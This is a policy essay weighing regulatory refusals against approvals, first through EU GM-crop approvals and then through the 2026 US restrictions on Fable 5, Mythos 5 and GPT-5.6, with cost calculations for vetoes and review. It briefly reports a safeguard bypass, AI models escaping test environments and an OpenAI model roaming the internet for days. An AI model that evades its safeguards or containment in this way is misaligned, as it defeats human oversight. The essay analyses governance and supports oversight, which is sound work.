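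An estimate of the harm from refusing a model must meet the same standard of evidence as an estimate of the harm from approving it. A claim such as "China will win" is too vague to use. The authority needs to know which developer would build a comparable model, how many months later, with what safeguards, and whether the refusal would change any of that. It should leave out danger that would arise either way, such as the risk from a rival's model that will appear in six months regardless, unless refusal would bring that model forward or leave people less prepared for it. The authority should then make the same comparison for a short delay, staged access and conditional approval, since one of these may prevent more harm than full release or full refusal.

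A refusal seldom leads to a world without the technology. Germany burned more coal after it closed its reactors. If an authority refuses a frontier model, people will still have the previous model, the developer may continue to run the new one internally, and a rival or an open-weight developer may offer something similar within months.

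## Finding the blocks that reduce no risk

Some refusals and delays have no effect on danger. An application may sit in an office for a year after the scientists have finished reviewing it, or a committee may split the same way over every product. The loss from such a delay is as large as the loss from one that researchers spend on safety, but *r*, the share of the danger it removes, is close to zero. An authority that finds these blocks can drop them without increasing risk.

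### Five questions to ask of a block

1. Does it depend on evidence of danger? It does not if the authority would have blocked the product whatever the tests had found.
2. Could evidence of safety lift it? The evidence need not exist yet, but someone should be able to describe it.
3. Does the time it takes produce information or protection? Testing, repairs and a head start for defenders count, but waiting in a queue does not.
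4. Does it fall on the dangerous product? A block that stops safe and dangerous products in equal proportion does not.
5. Would a cheaper measure protect as well?

A block has no basis in risk if it ignores evidence of danger and no evidence of safety could lift it. Refusing every model may still have a basis in risk. When tests are weak and a false approval would be catastrophic, the best cutoff may be so strict that almost no model passes. That policy depends on an estimate of the danger, and a better test could make it unnecessary.

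The table applies the questions to five features of the EU's system for GM crops.

| Feature | Depends on evidence of danger? | Could evidence of safety lift it? | Time brings information or protection? | Falls on dangerous products? | Would a cheaper measure do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlocked votes | Very little | Rarely | No | No | Yes |
| Missed deadlines | No | No | Little sign of it | No | Yes |
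| New data demands during review | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| National opt-outs | No | No | No | No | Not meant as protection |
| Rules triggered by breeding method | Partly | Yes, crop by crop | Sometimes | Poorly | Yes |

### Votes that almost never reach a majority

Smart and colleagues collected the member states' votes between December 2003 and early 2015 on 50 crops that EFSA had found safe. The states voted 61 times in the standing committee and 57 times at the higher level (the Council of ministers and later the Appeal Committee). They reached a qualified majority once in the standing committee and never at the higher level.

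The votes were often not close. In October 2014 a Monsanto oilseed rape needed 260 of the 352 weighted votes and received 140. If France, Germany, Italy and Poland had all changed sides, it would still have been six votes short.

The economists used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of a vote in favour. They counted abstentions and absences as opposition, because only votes in favour help to reach the majority. Their first model included only the country voting. They then added the year, the crop, its new trait, its intended use and whether the developer was European. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the country alone scored 0.44 for votes at the higher level, and adding all the other factors raised the score only to 0.47. In the standing committee, Finland supported every crop and Austria supported none.

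Governments were somewhat less willing to support oilseed rape and, in the standing committee, crops that farmers would plant in Europe. This may reflect real concern about risk, since a planted crop can affect the surrounding environment more than an imported one. Support also grew slowly over time.

EFSA had found all these crops safe, so the data cannot show how governments would have voted on a dangerous one. A government that greatly feared every GM crop would vote the same way each time, as would one that ignored the evidence, and the regression could not separate the two. But in a 2015 fact sheet, the European Commission said that governments' reasons were sometimes scientific but in most cases reflected wider debates at home. It also called the repeated deadlock unique among the thousands of decisions that go through such committees each year.

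An AI equivalent would be a board of ministries that had to approve each model after evaluators had cleared it, and whose members each voted the same way regardless of the model. Such a board would not be justified even if the danger were real, because it would stop safe and dangerous models alike. If every model above some level were too dangerous to release, legislators could openly refuse them all. Otherwise the authority should publish its criteria in advance, and a board member who objects should have to name a hazard and give evidence for it.

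### Missed deadlines

Three trade associations complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They said the Commission had missed its three-month deadline for draft decisions on 20 applications, and they put the average delay at about 16 months per product. The longest delay on the Ombudsman's list, for renewing a maize permit, had reached 53 months by September 2014.

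The Commission also took an average of 3.5 months to decide after the Appeal Committee had deadlocked. According to the associations, it had usually taken less than a month between 2011 and 2013. The law set no deadline for this step.

The Commission admitted missing the three-month deadline. It said it had to translate public comments, consult applicants and sometimes gather more scientific data, and that it held an extra meeting for EFSA to present its findings to the member states. Some of this work may have produced useful information, but in January 2016 the Ombudsman found no convincing reason for the delays, called them systemic and ruled them maladministration. The Commission decided 19 of the 20 applications during the inquiry, which suggests that missing evidence had not been the main obstacle.

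For AI, the equivalent would be a finished evaluation that waited months for an official's signature. At the earlier illustrative cost of $155 billion a year, a 16-month wait for one model would cost about $207 billion. The wait would protect people for only part of that time, because openly published models have matched leading closed ones on cyber tasks within four to seven months.

If a model is dangerous, that could partly justify a delay during which nobody is reviewing it. Nobody outside the company can misuse the model while it waits for approval, and safety researchers may make progress in the meantime. But a backlog delays models according to their place in the queue, regardless of how dangerous they are. An authority that wants this protection should order a delay for a stated purpose and set a date by which it must decide.

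### Data demands that change during review

CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017) recounts the longest-running case, that of maize 1507, an insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crop. In 2001, the seed company Pioneer applied for approval for farmers to grow it. EFSA concluded in 2005 that it would not harm health or the environment if used as proposed. The Commission asked EFSA for further assessments many times, and EFSA's advice became more nuanced, but its basic conclusion stayed the same. Pioneer twice won court cases against the Commission because the Commission had failed to follow the procedure.

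After another deadlocked vote in February 2014, scientists published new papers on the possible environmental effects of insect-resistant maize. The Commission asked EFSA to examine them, and in 2016 EFSA found no reason to change its conclusions. In January 2017, almost 16 years after the application, the member states voted and again failed to reach a qualified majority.

The general standard rose during the same period. EFSA issued stricter guidance on environmental risk in 2010. *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) required the Commission to build that guidance into the law by April 2017, partly to take better account of long-term effects and of harm to species other than the pest. It is hard to tell how much of the 16 years came from new demands for data, because lawsuits and deadlocked votes overlapped with them.

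It was reasonable to ask EFSA about the new papers, because there was evidence of possible danger and an answer could have resolved the concern. The later vote is harder to defend, because there was still no decision even after EFSA gave a reassuring answer.

New demands for data are much easier to justify for frontier models. If a model escapes its test environment in an unexpected way, an authority would be reckless to ignore that just because the next developer had already filed its application. GPT-5.6 Sol failed a hacking test that its successors passed within months, so test requirements set at the start of a long review could easily be out of date by the end. Developers still need protection from endless demands, so the rules could require the authority to name the hazard behind each new test, explain why existing evidence does not cover it, and state which result would settle the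 matter.

### National bans on grounds other than safety

The same 2015 directive gave governments their right to ban GM crops at home. During the approval process, a government can ask the applicant to exclude its territory, and the exclusion takes effect unless the applicant objects within 30 days. If the applicant objects, the government can ban the crop once the EU has approved it, on grounds such as land use, farm policy or socioeconomic effects. The ban must be proportionate, must not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment, and cannot stop imports.

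Roger's *In the Public Interest* notes that Norway already had a similar right under its agreement with the EU, while the Commission had always limited its own decisions to safety. These bans are therefore, by design, not based on risk, so safety data cannot lift them.

Legislators also hoped that governments free to ban a crop at home would stop blocking it for everyone else. Smart and colleagues predicted that this freedom would not produce a qualified majority, and the vote on maize 1507 supported their prediction. By January 2017, 19 member states had excluded all or part of their territory from growing it. According to CAP Reform, support had risen from five states in 2014 to eight and opposition had fallen from 19 to 13, but neither side had the required majority.

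An AI equivalent would be a national ban on a model because it might displace workers or weaken a local language. Such a ban might achieve its aim, but it would give little protection against catastrophe. GM maize mostly affects the land around it, and the directive requires countries that grow GM crops to limit contamination across borders. By contrast, a criminal abroad could still use a banned model to attack the country's hospitals, and an engineered pandemic would cross the border. National opt-outs are therefore least effective against the greatest dangers. Harms that spread need a shared approval process, and governments can regulate local uses separately.

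### Rules triggered by how a product was made

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer methods of gene editing were not exempt from EU law on GM crops. Two plants with identical DNA could then face different rules because one was produced by gene editing and the other by conventional crossing. Laboratories could not always tell such plants apart, so the rule was also hard to enforce.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) changes this for plants whose breeders altered DNA at chosen places or inserted genetic material from plants that could crossbreed with them. It takes effect on 17 July 2028, and until then the old rules apply, according to the European Commission. It creates two categories:

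- Category 1 plants have changes that could also arise in nature or through ordinary breeding. For example, a small substitution or insertion can be at most 20 DNA letters long, and a plant can have at most 20 changes for each copy of its genome. Once an authority has confirmed that a plant meets the criteria, most GM rules no longer apply to it.
- Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need authorisation. So does any edited plant whose breeder meant it to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide.

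Plants with genes from species that could not crossbreed with them stay under the old law.

EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes the reform as a shift towards judging plants by their genetic makeup instead of how breeders made them. The shift is incomplete because the exclusion of herbicide-tolerant plants applies only to edited plants, so a conventionally bred plant with the same trait avoids it. Yet the EU's reason for the exclusion is that careless use of herbicide-tolerant plants can produce resistant weeds, whatever the breeding technique.

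On the day Parliament passed the reform, opponents accused legislators of failing farmers, consumers and breeders and of abolishing their minimum rights, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). Shoppers do lose some information, because the seed of a category 1 plant must carry a label but the food need not. Patents are another concern. The law requires applicants to disclose the patents they know about, and the Commission must study whether patents harm small breeders and farmers. These objections are serious, but food labels and patent rules would address them more directly than a full safety review of each plant.

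Another objection is that the number of genetic changes does not measure danger. One small edit could raise the level of a natural toxin, while 20 others might do no harm. Ordinary breeding can also raise toxin levels, so this objection supports testing risky traits in all new plants, as the National Academies committee recommended.

The nearest AI equivalent is a rule that covers every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is a better guide to danger than breeding method, because more of it usually produces a more capable model. Still, a small model trained on a stronger model's answers might be good at hacking, and a very large weather model might be harmless. A computing threshold is most useful before training, when there is no model to test. After training, the authority should base its decision on what the model can do. It should also revise the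 threshold as training becomes more efficient.

### A procedure that has to reach a decision

The 2026 regulation also sets out a way to avoid gridlock. When a breeder wants to run a field trial of a category 1 plant, the procedure is as follows:

1. A national authority checks the plant against the published criteria and reports within 30 working days.
2. The Commission and other member states have 20 days to object. They must give reasons, and the objection must concern whether the plant meets the criteria.
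3. If nobody objects, the national authority decides within another ten working days.
4. If someone objects, the Commission consults EFSA and prepares a decision within 45 working days.

An uncontested case should therefore take about 11 weeks. A government's dislike of gene editing is not grounds for an objection. For plants that need a full risk assessment, applicants must supply most kinds of specialised data only if they are relevant to a specific way the plant might do harm. Anyone directly affected can ask the Commission to review EFSA's decision, or its failure to make one, and the Commission must answer within two months.

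An AI authority could adopt the same structure but would need different deadlines, because finding out whether a model would resist human control is much harder than counting genetic changes. Treating a missed deadline as approval would also be dangerous when a false approval could kill millions of people. A court or review board could instead order the authority to decide by a new date and explain the delay publicly. Outside evaluators should also be able to appeal approvals, because otherwise only developers would challenge the authority's mistakes.

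### Why a random veto is never the best policy

A veto unrelated to risk works like a lottery. Suppose that a model has passed its safety test, and let *h* be the remaining chance that it is harmful. Someone then vetoes a share *v* of the models that passed, without regard to their danger. With *B* and *L* again standing for the harm done by a false refusal and a false approval, the expected cost per model is

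(1 − *v*) × *hL* + *v* × (1 − *h*)*B*.

This cost is linear in *v*, so vetoing some of the models at random can never beat both passing them all and refusing them all. The best share to veto is zero if releasing a model that passed has a lower expected cost than refusing it, and 100 per cent if releasing it has a higher expected cost. If the two costs are equal, the share makes no difference.

The earlier example had 1,000 models, ten of them harmful, and a test with a *d′* of 2. A false refusal counts as 1 unit of harm and a false approval as 1,000. The strict test below uses the best cutoff for those weights. The lax test uses the cutoff that would be best if both errors were equally bad.

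| Share of passed models vetoed at random | Total cost with the strict test | Total cost with the lax test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 712 | 9,028 |
| Half | 851 | 5,009 |
| All | 990 | 990 |

Only about 1 in 2,800 models that pass the strict test is harmful. Vetoing half of them blocks another 217 harmless models and stops, on average, less than a tenth of a harmful one. Vetoing half of the models that pass the lax test nearly halves the loss, but refusing every model would reduce it much further, and using the strict cutoff would be better still.

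The straight line rests on the assumption that the models' harms and benefits add up. People may gain much less from a tenth similar model than from the first, so it could be best to approve only some of them, but choosing at random would still be a poor method. If the authority tightened the strict test until it refused as many models as the random veto does, the cost would be 801 instead of 851. Random choice can be useful for learning, for example if an authority gives a randomly chosen half of a group of vetted users early access and compares the results with the other half.

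A random veto also weakens the incentive to make models safe. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion to a developer, and $100 million of safety work would raise its chance of passing the test by 15 percentage points. The work is worth $150 million to the developer if passing guarantees approval, but only $75 million if half of the models that pass are then vetoed, so the developer would no longer pay for it. Little is lost when a company skips such work on a harmless product, but this may be the veto's worst effect when the product could cause a catastrophe.

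### Whether extra vetoes insure against mistakes

Defenders of extra veto points argue that assessors can be wrong. EFSA might overlook a danger, and a second body with a veto might catch it. This is a good argument when the risk is catastrophic, provided the second body has evidence of its own.

Suppose that each reviewer wrongly refuses 10 per cent of harmless models and misses 20 per cent of harmful ones, that reviewers make their mistakes independently, and that a model needs approval from all of them. With the same 1,000 models and the same costs, the results are:

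| Reviewers | Harmless models refused | Harmful models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 2,099 |
| 2 | 19% | 4% | 588 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.8% | 348 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 409 |

Three reviewers are best here. The second and third catch many more harmful models, but beyond three, the extra false refusals outweigh the gain. If refusing a safe model were as bad as approving a harmful one, as was closer to the case for GM food, even one reviewer would lead to a loss of 101, compared with 10 for approving everything. A real catastrophic risk can therefore justify vetoes that would be wasteful for crops.

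The result changes if the reviewers are not independent. Suppose five reviewers all rely on the same safety report and miss the same harmful models, but each objects to different harmless ones. The loss then rises to 2,405, more than with a single reviewer. The EU's votes resembled this arrangement. Governments had EFSA's opinion when they voted, and which country was voting predicted its vote far better than any feature of the crop. Some governments raised scientific objections, which may have provided some protection.

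For frontier models, a second veto is worth having if its holder can examine the model directly and use different evidence from the first evaluator, such as training records. A minister who reads only the first evaluator's summary is unlikely to catch what that evaluator missed.

### Votes that express other values

Another defence is that voters may care about more than safety. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, objected that the law forced the Commission to authorise GM crops for import when a clear majority of member states opposed them. He wanted the views of elected governments to have "at least the same weight as scientific advice". CAP Reform's figures for maize 1507 partly support him, because 19 of the 28 governments opposed growing it in 2014 but only 13 did in 2017.

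The random veto calculation leaves out objections unrelated to safety. Such objections could be strong enough to justify refusing even a perfectly safe product. But they would apply to every product with the feature people dislike. They would therefore support a consistent rule, such as a ban on growing any GM crops in a region, and not a deadlock that delays some crops and releases others depending on the state of the queue.

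This defence is strongest when voters decide about their own territory and state their reasons openly. The 2015 directive largely meets those conditions, since it lets a country ban planting only within its own borders and requires it to give reasons. Similarly, a parliament could bar AI companions for children without showing that they might cause a catastrophe.

The case for blocking a model is much weaker when a government uses a safety procedure to pursue another aim, such as protecting jobs. If an authority calls the model unsafe, its developer will spend money on more safety tests, but no test result can answer a worry about jobs. Calling the model unsafe would also mislead voters about how dangerous it is, and they might take the next warning less seriously. The government should instead propose a law about jobs, which people can debate on its merits.

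## Applying the test to US restrictions on AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of the most capable AI models on the market, and their developer responded by switching them off for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory approval of new models. No law required AI models to be approved before release, but for 18 days the restriction had much the same effect as a refusal of approval.

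### From voluntary testing to a worldwide shutdown

Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. They may also work with officials to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

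On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations doing defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including those inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

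The letter followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power but also competes with it. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that people could use the model for cyberattacks. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

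Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that Lutnick had given no specifics and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the software flaws it revealed minor and already known. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but other laboratories could check its claim about rival models.

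On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on future releases. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

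OpenAI met a similar obstacle before its model was released. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to hold back a launch. About 20 companies received the model the following day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* describes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer.

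After further tests by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, described the release as having a green light from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was up to the companies. This is consistent with the executive order, but a competitor had just lost its two newest products, so OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional.

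### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, believes this was the first time the department had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

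Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner a copy of a model's weights would probably qualify. But a customer who types a question into a model on Anthropic's servers receives only an answer. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release of it, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also cited a regulation on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although its letter covered foreigners of every nationality and identified no military use.

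The government could argue that access amounts to release because foreign laboratories can distil a model from its answers. The Harvard analysis finds this unconvincing, since the rules exempt compiled software even though skilled engineers can reverse-engineer it. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. This argument applies much better to dangerous answers than to recipes and essays, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would still have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

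Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Because no court ruled on the question, the next developer to receive such a letter will not know whether it is lawful.

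### Five answers about the June restrictions

The five questions for finding wasteful blocks are whether the block depends on evidence of danger, whether evidence of safety could lift it, whether the delay provides information or protection, whether the block applies to dangerous products, and whether a less burdensome measure would be enough.

At least the timing of the Fable order depended on evidence. Officials acted about a day after Amazon's findings reached the government, whereas EU member states voted the same way whatever the crop. It is less clear that the evidence explains why officials chose Anthropic. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon had been in conflict with Anthropic since February, and in March it labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on how the military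 used its models. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the order makes it less likely that officials were only singling out Anthropic, but doesn't rule out hostility as one motive.

Evidence of safety probably helped end the restriction. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. But nobody had announced beforehand what result would be good enough. The Atlantic Council reports that Lutnick's terms also included promises to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. These promises may be useful, but they are not evidence about whether Fable 5 was safe in June, and a company with a safe model might still have had to make them.

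The 18 days produced a repair and more testing. Whether people were safer in the meantime depends on what Amazon had found. If weaker models could do the same work, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 became unavailable. But if the bypass was the first sign of a wider flaw in the safeguards, keeping the model from the public while engineers searched for that flaw could have been very valuable.

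A rough calculation shows how sure the government needed to be. Suppose, as before, that a new model adds $155 billion a year to the US economy. Losing the model for three days costs about $1.3 billion, which is worthwhile if the pause lowers the chance of a $1 trillion cyberattack by at least 0.13 percentage points. Losing it for 18 days costs about $7.6 billion, so the pause would have to lower that chance by at least 0.76 points. The true cost may have been lower, because Fable 5 was only three days old and customers could go back to its predecessor, or higher, because the estimate leaves out foreign users and the disruption from a sudden loss of service. Either way, a brief emergency stop needs much less evidence than a long one, so officials should have had a stronger case by the second week than on the first evening.

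The order was poorly targeted because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. A ban based on nationality blocks a hospital's security team in Canada but allows a criminal in Ohio. In practice the order cut off both, because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. It also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom might have been needed for the repair. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June was better targeted, because it gave the model with the stronger unguarded abilities to vetted defenders while the public waited.

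In principle, Anthropic could have taken the less disruptive course of keeping Fable 5 running while it trained its new filter, with closer monitoring or a temporary block on the affected kinds of request. But if Sacks is right that the company refused to act, officials needed some way to compel it. Export law let them require a licence for all foreigners, which was far broader than the problem.

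The limited release of GPT-5.6 looks better on most of these points. It lasted 13 days, CAISI used them for testing, and some organisations could use the model throughout. Nobody lost a service they already relied on. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the norm. That objection is hard to assess without knowing which organisations had access. The delay gave them a head start if most were defending important systems, but it protected hardly anyone if they were just favoured customers. The government published no finding about what made the model risky, and OpenAI's own tests had put it below the company's "Critical" level.

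Outsiders know Amazon's findings about Fable 5 mainly through descriptions by Sacks and Anthropic, who disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request. Without the technical report and the messages from those two days, outsiders can't tell whether the Fable 5 case was a false refusal.

The faults in the procedure are easier to establish, and would remain even if the officials were right about the danger. The government had no published standard for restricting a model, no written finding explaining its decision, and no set route of appeal. The public saw Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. This can also reduce safety later. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if doing so can lead to a sudden ban, and an authority that hears about fewer weaknesses will approve dangerous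 models more often.

### Competing plans for the next emergency

The Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval for AI but concluded that the informal system was even worse. A formal regulator has powers set by Congress and must tie its decisions to specific risks, give reasons and hear appeals. Under the informal system, Cato argues, companies that decline a "voluntary" test can expect retaliation and have no effective way to challenge it.

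As Cato argues, a company can prepare more easily for known rules than for unknown ones, but a formal process does not guarantee a quick or well-founded decision. The EU's approval process for GM crops had deadlines, published scientific opinions and courts, yet maize 1507 went almost 16 years without a decision. Anthropic's models were available again in less than three weeks. The informal system was faster partly because two powerful parties wanted a deal, and a small developer without access to cabinet secretaries might have waited much longer.

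Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a permanent review agency built around CAISI. It would examine each frontier model for 30 days before release, largely while the developer ran its own tests, and publish unclassified findings. For an urgent threat it could carry out a 72-hour review, impose a temporary order and then issue a written decision within 30 days. Three days would be enough, he argues, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run. Its response would depend on what it found:

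| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow bypass of the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who would misuse the model | Narrower access and more detailed logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can get around | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

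By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 belonged in the first row, while Sacks's description of a "cyber weapon" would put it in the third or fourth. The agency would have helped mainly by finding out which of them was right. The deadlines alone would not have helped, because a temporary order could have lasted longer than the actual shutdown.

Rasser's agency would also be cheap. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites one estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year, roughly the cost of going five hours without a new model in the illustration above.

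The weakest part of the plan is its rule that the government always bears the burden of proof and that orders lapse if it misses a deadline. This rule is sensible for a narrow bypass in a model already on sale. But good tests do not yet exist for a new model that might escape human control, so the agency could easily fail to prove a real danger. If the possible harm is millions of deaths, the developer should have to provide the evidence, and a missed deadline should not release the model automatically.

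*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. Dean Ball later worked at the White House's science and technology office and has since moved to OpenAI, one of the companies such a law would cover. An auditor with access to a whole company could examine how it contains models in training, who can copy the weights and how staff respond to warnings. That would cover dangers that a review before release misses, and a good audit would not delay any product. But on 12 June, officials could not have used an audit of Anthropic's general practices to determine whether one new bypass was dangerous. A government worried about catastrophe therefore has reason to want both company audits and model tests.

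Others defend the power to act quickly. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in July, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that escapes will become more likely as models improve, and says OpenAI's models had already roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

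Four days is long enough for an official to step in, so an emergency power could have been useful there. In faster cases the developer has to act first. When an OpenAI agent got out in September, the company's alarm alerted human reviewers within 18 minutes, and no government order could have arrived in that time. A legal power to shut down a model would matter more if a developer refused to stop it or wanted to restart it before repairing the fault.

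The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps keep the power to overrule the president. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of broad, continuing harm, sent to Congress within 48 hours, and would have emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing them. Anthropic has also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

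These proposals would keep the emergency power and remove much of the waste around it. Writing down a finding takes officials hours and need not delay an urgent order. But requiring "broad, continuing harm" is too narrow a standard for a catastrophe, because the government would have to wait until people were already being hurt. A credible risk of severe harm should be enough to justify an order for the first few days.

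### The secret review framework

The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in early August but decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. It also reports that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds, which models were covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

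Keeping the exact hacking tests secret is defensible, because developers who knew them could train models to do well or badly on them, and a detailed description might help attackers. But the government has also hidden the rules, which these reasons don't justify. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that officials could state publicly which kinds of ability trigger a review, how much evidence they require and how the NSA's director reaches a decision.

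Secrecy may also keep developers out of the scheme. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) describes an industry worry that firms that had not been briefed would know too little to take part. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

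According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, a term it does not clearly define. Leaving out open models spares small developers some paperwork, but it also excludes the releases that are hardest to reverse. A voluntary American scheme could not have bound Chinese developers of open models, but it could have offered to test American open models.

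Early testing under the framework can add protection if testers find weaknesses and the developer fixes them before release. It also gives defenders a head start when the trusted partners are well chosen. Keeping the criteria secret adds little to either benefit and makes unnecessary delays harder to detect, because outsiders cannot tell whether a delay is based on evidence or favouritism. Developers also cannot prepare for a threshold they do not know.

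### The White House accord

On 29 September AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

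This is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, and it could add protection that the June restrictions did not. Auditors who can inspect training and internal use might find the kind of weak isolation that let several models escape in 2026. Since no release has to wait for an audit, false refusals should do almost no harm.

The protection the voluntary accord adds will depend on details that were still missing in early December. Companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may begin without an agreed definition of adequate. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also favour a lenient one, and the accord does not oblige it to act on a bad report. Legislators could address both problems by having a public body accredit the auditors and requiring companies to send that body any serious findings. The accord also does not supply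 the missing procedure for emergencies. If another researcher reports a dangerous bypass, officials could still use the same export rules, with no published standard for applying them.
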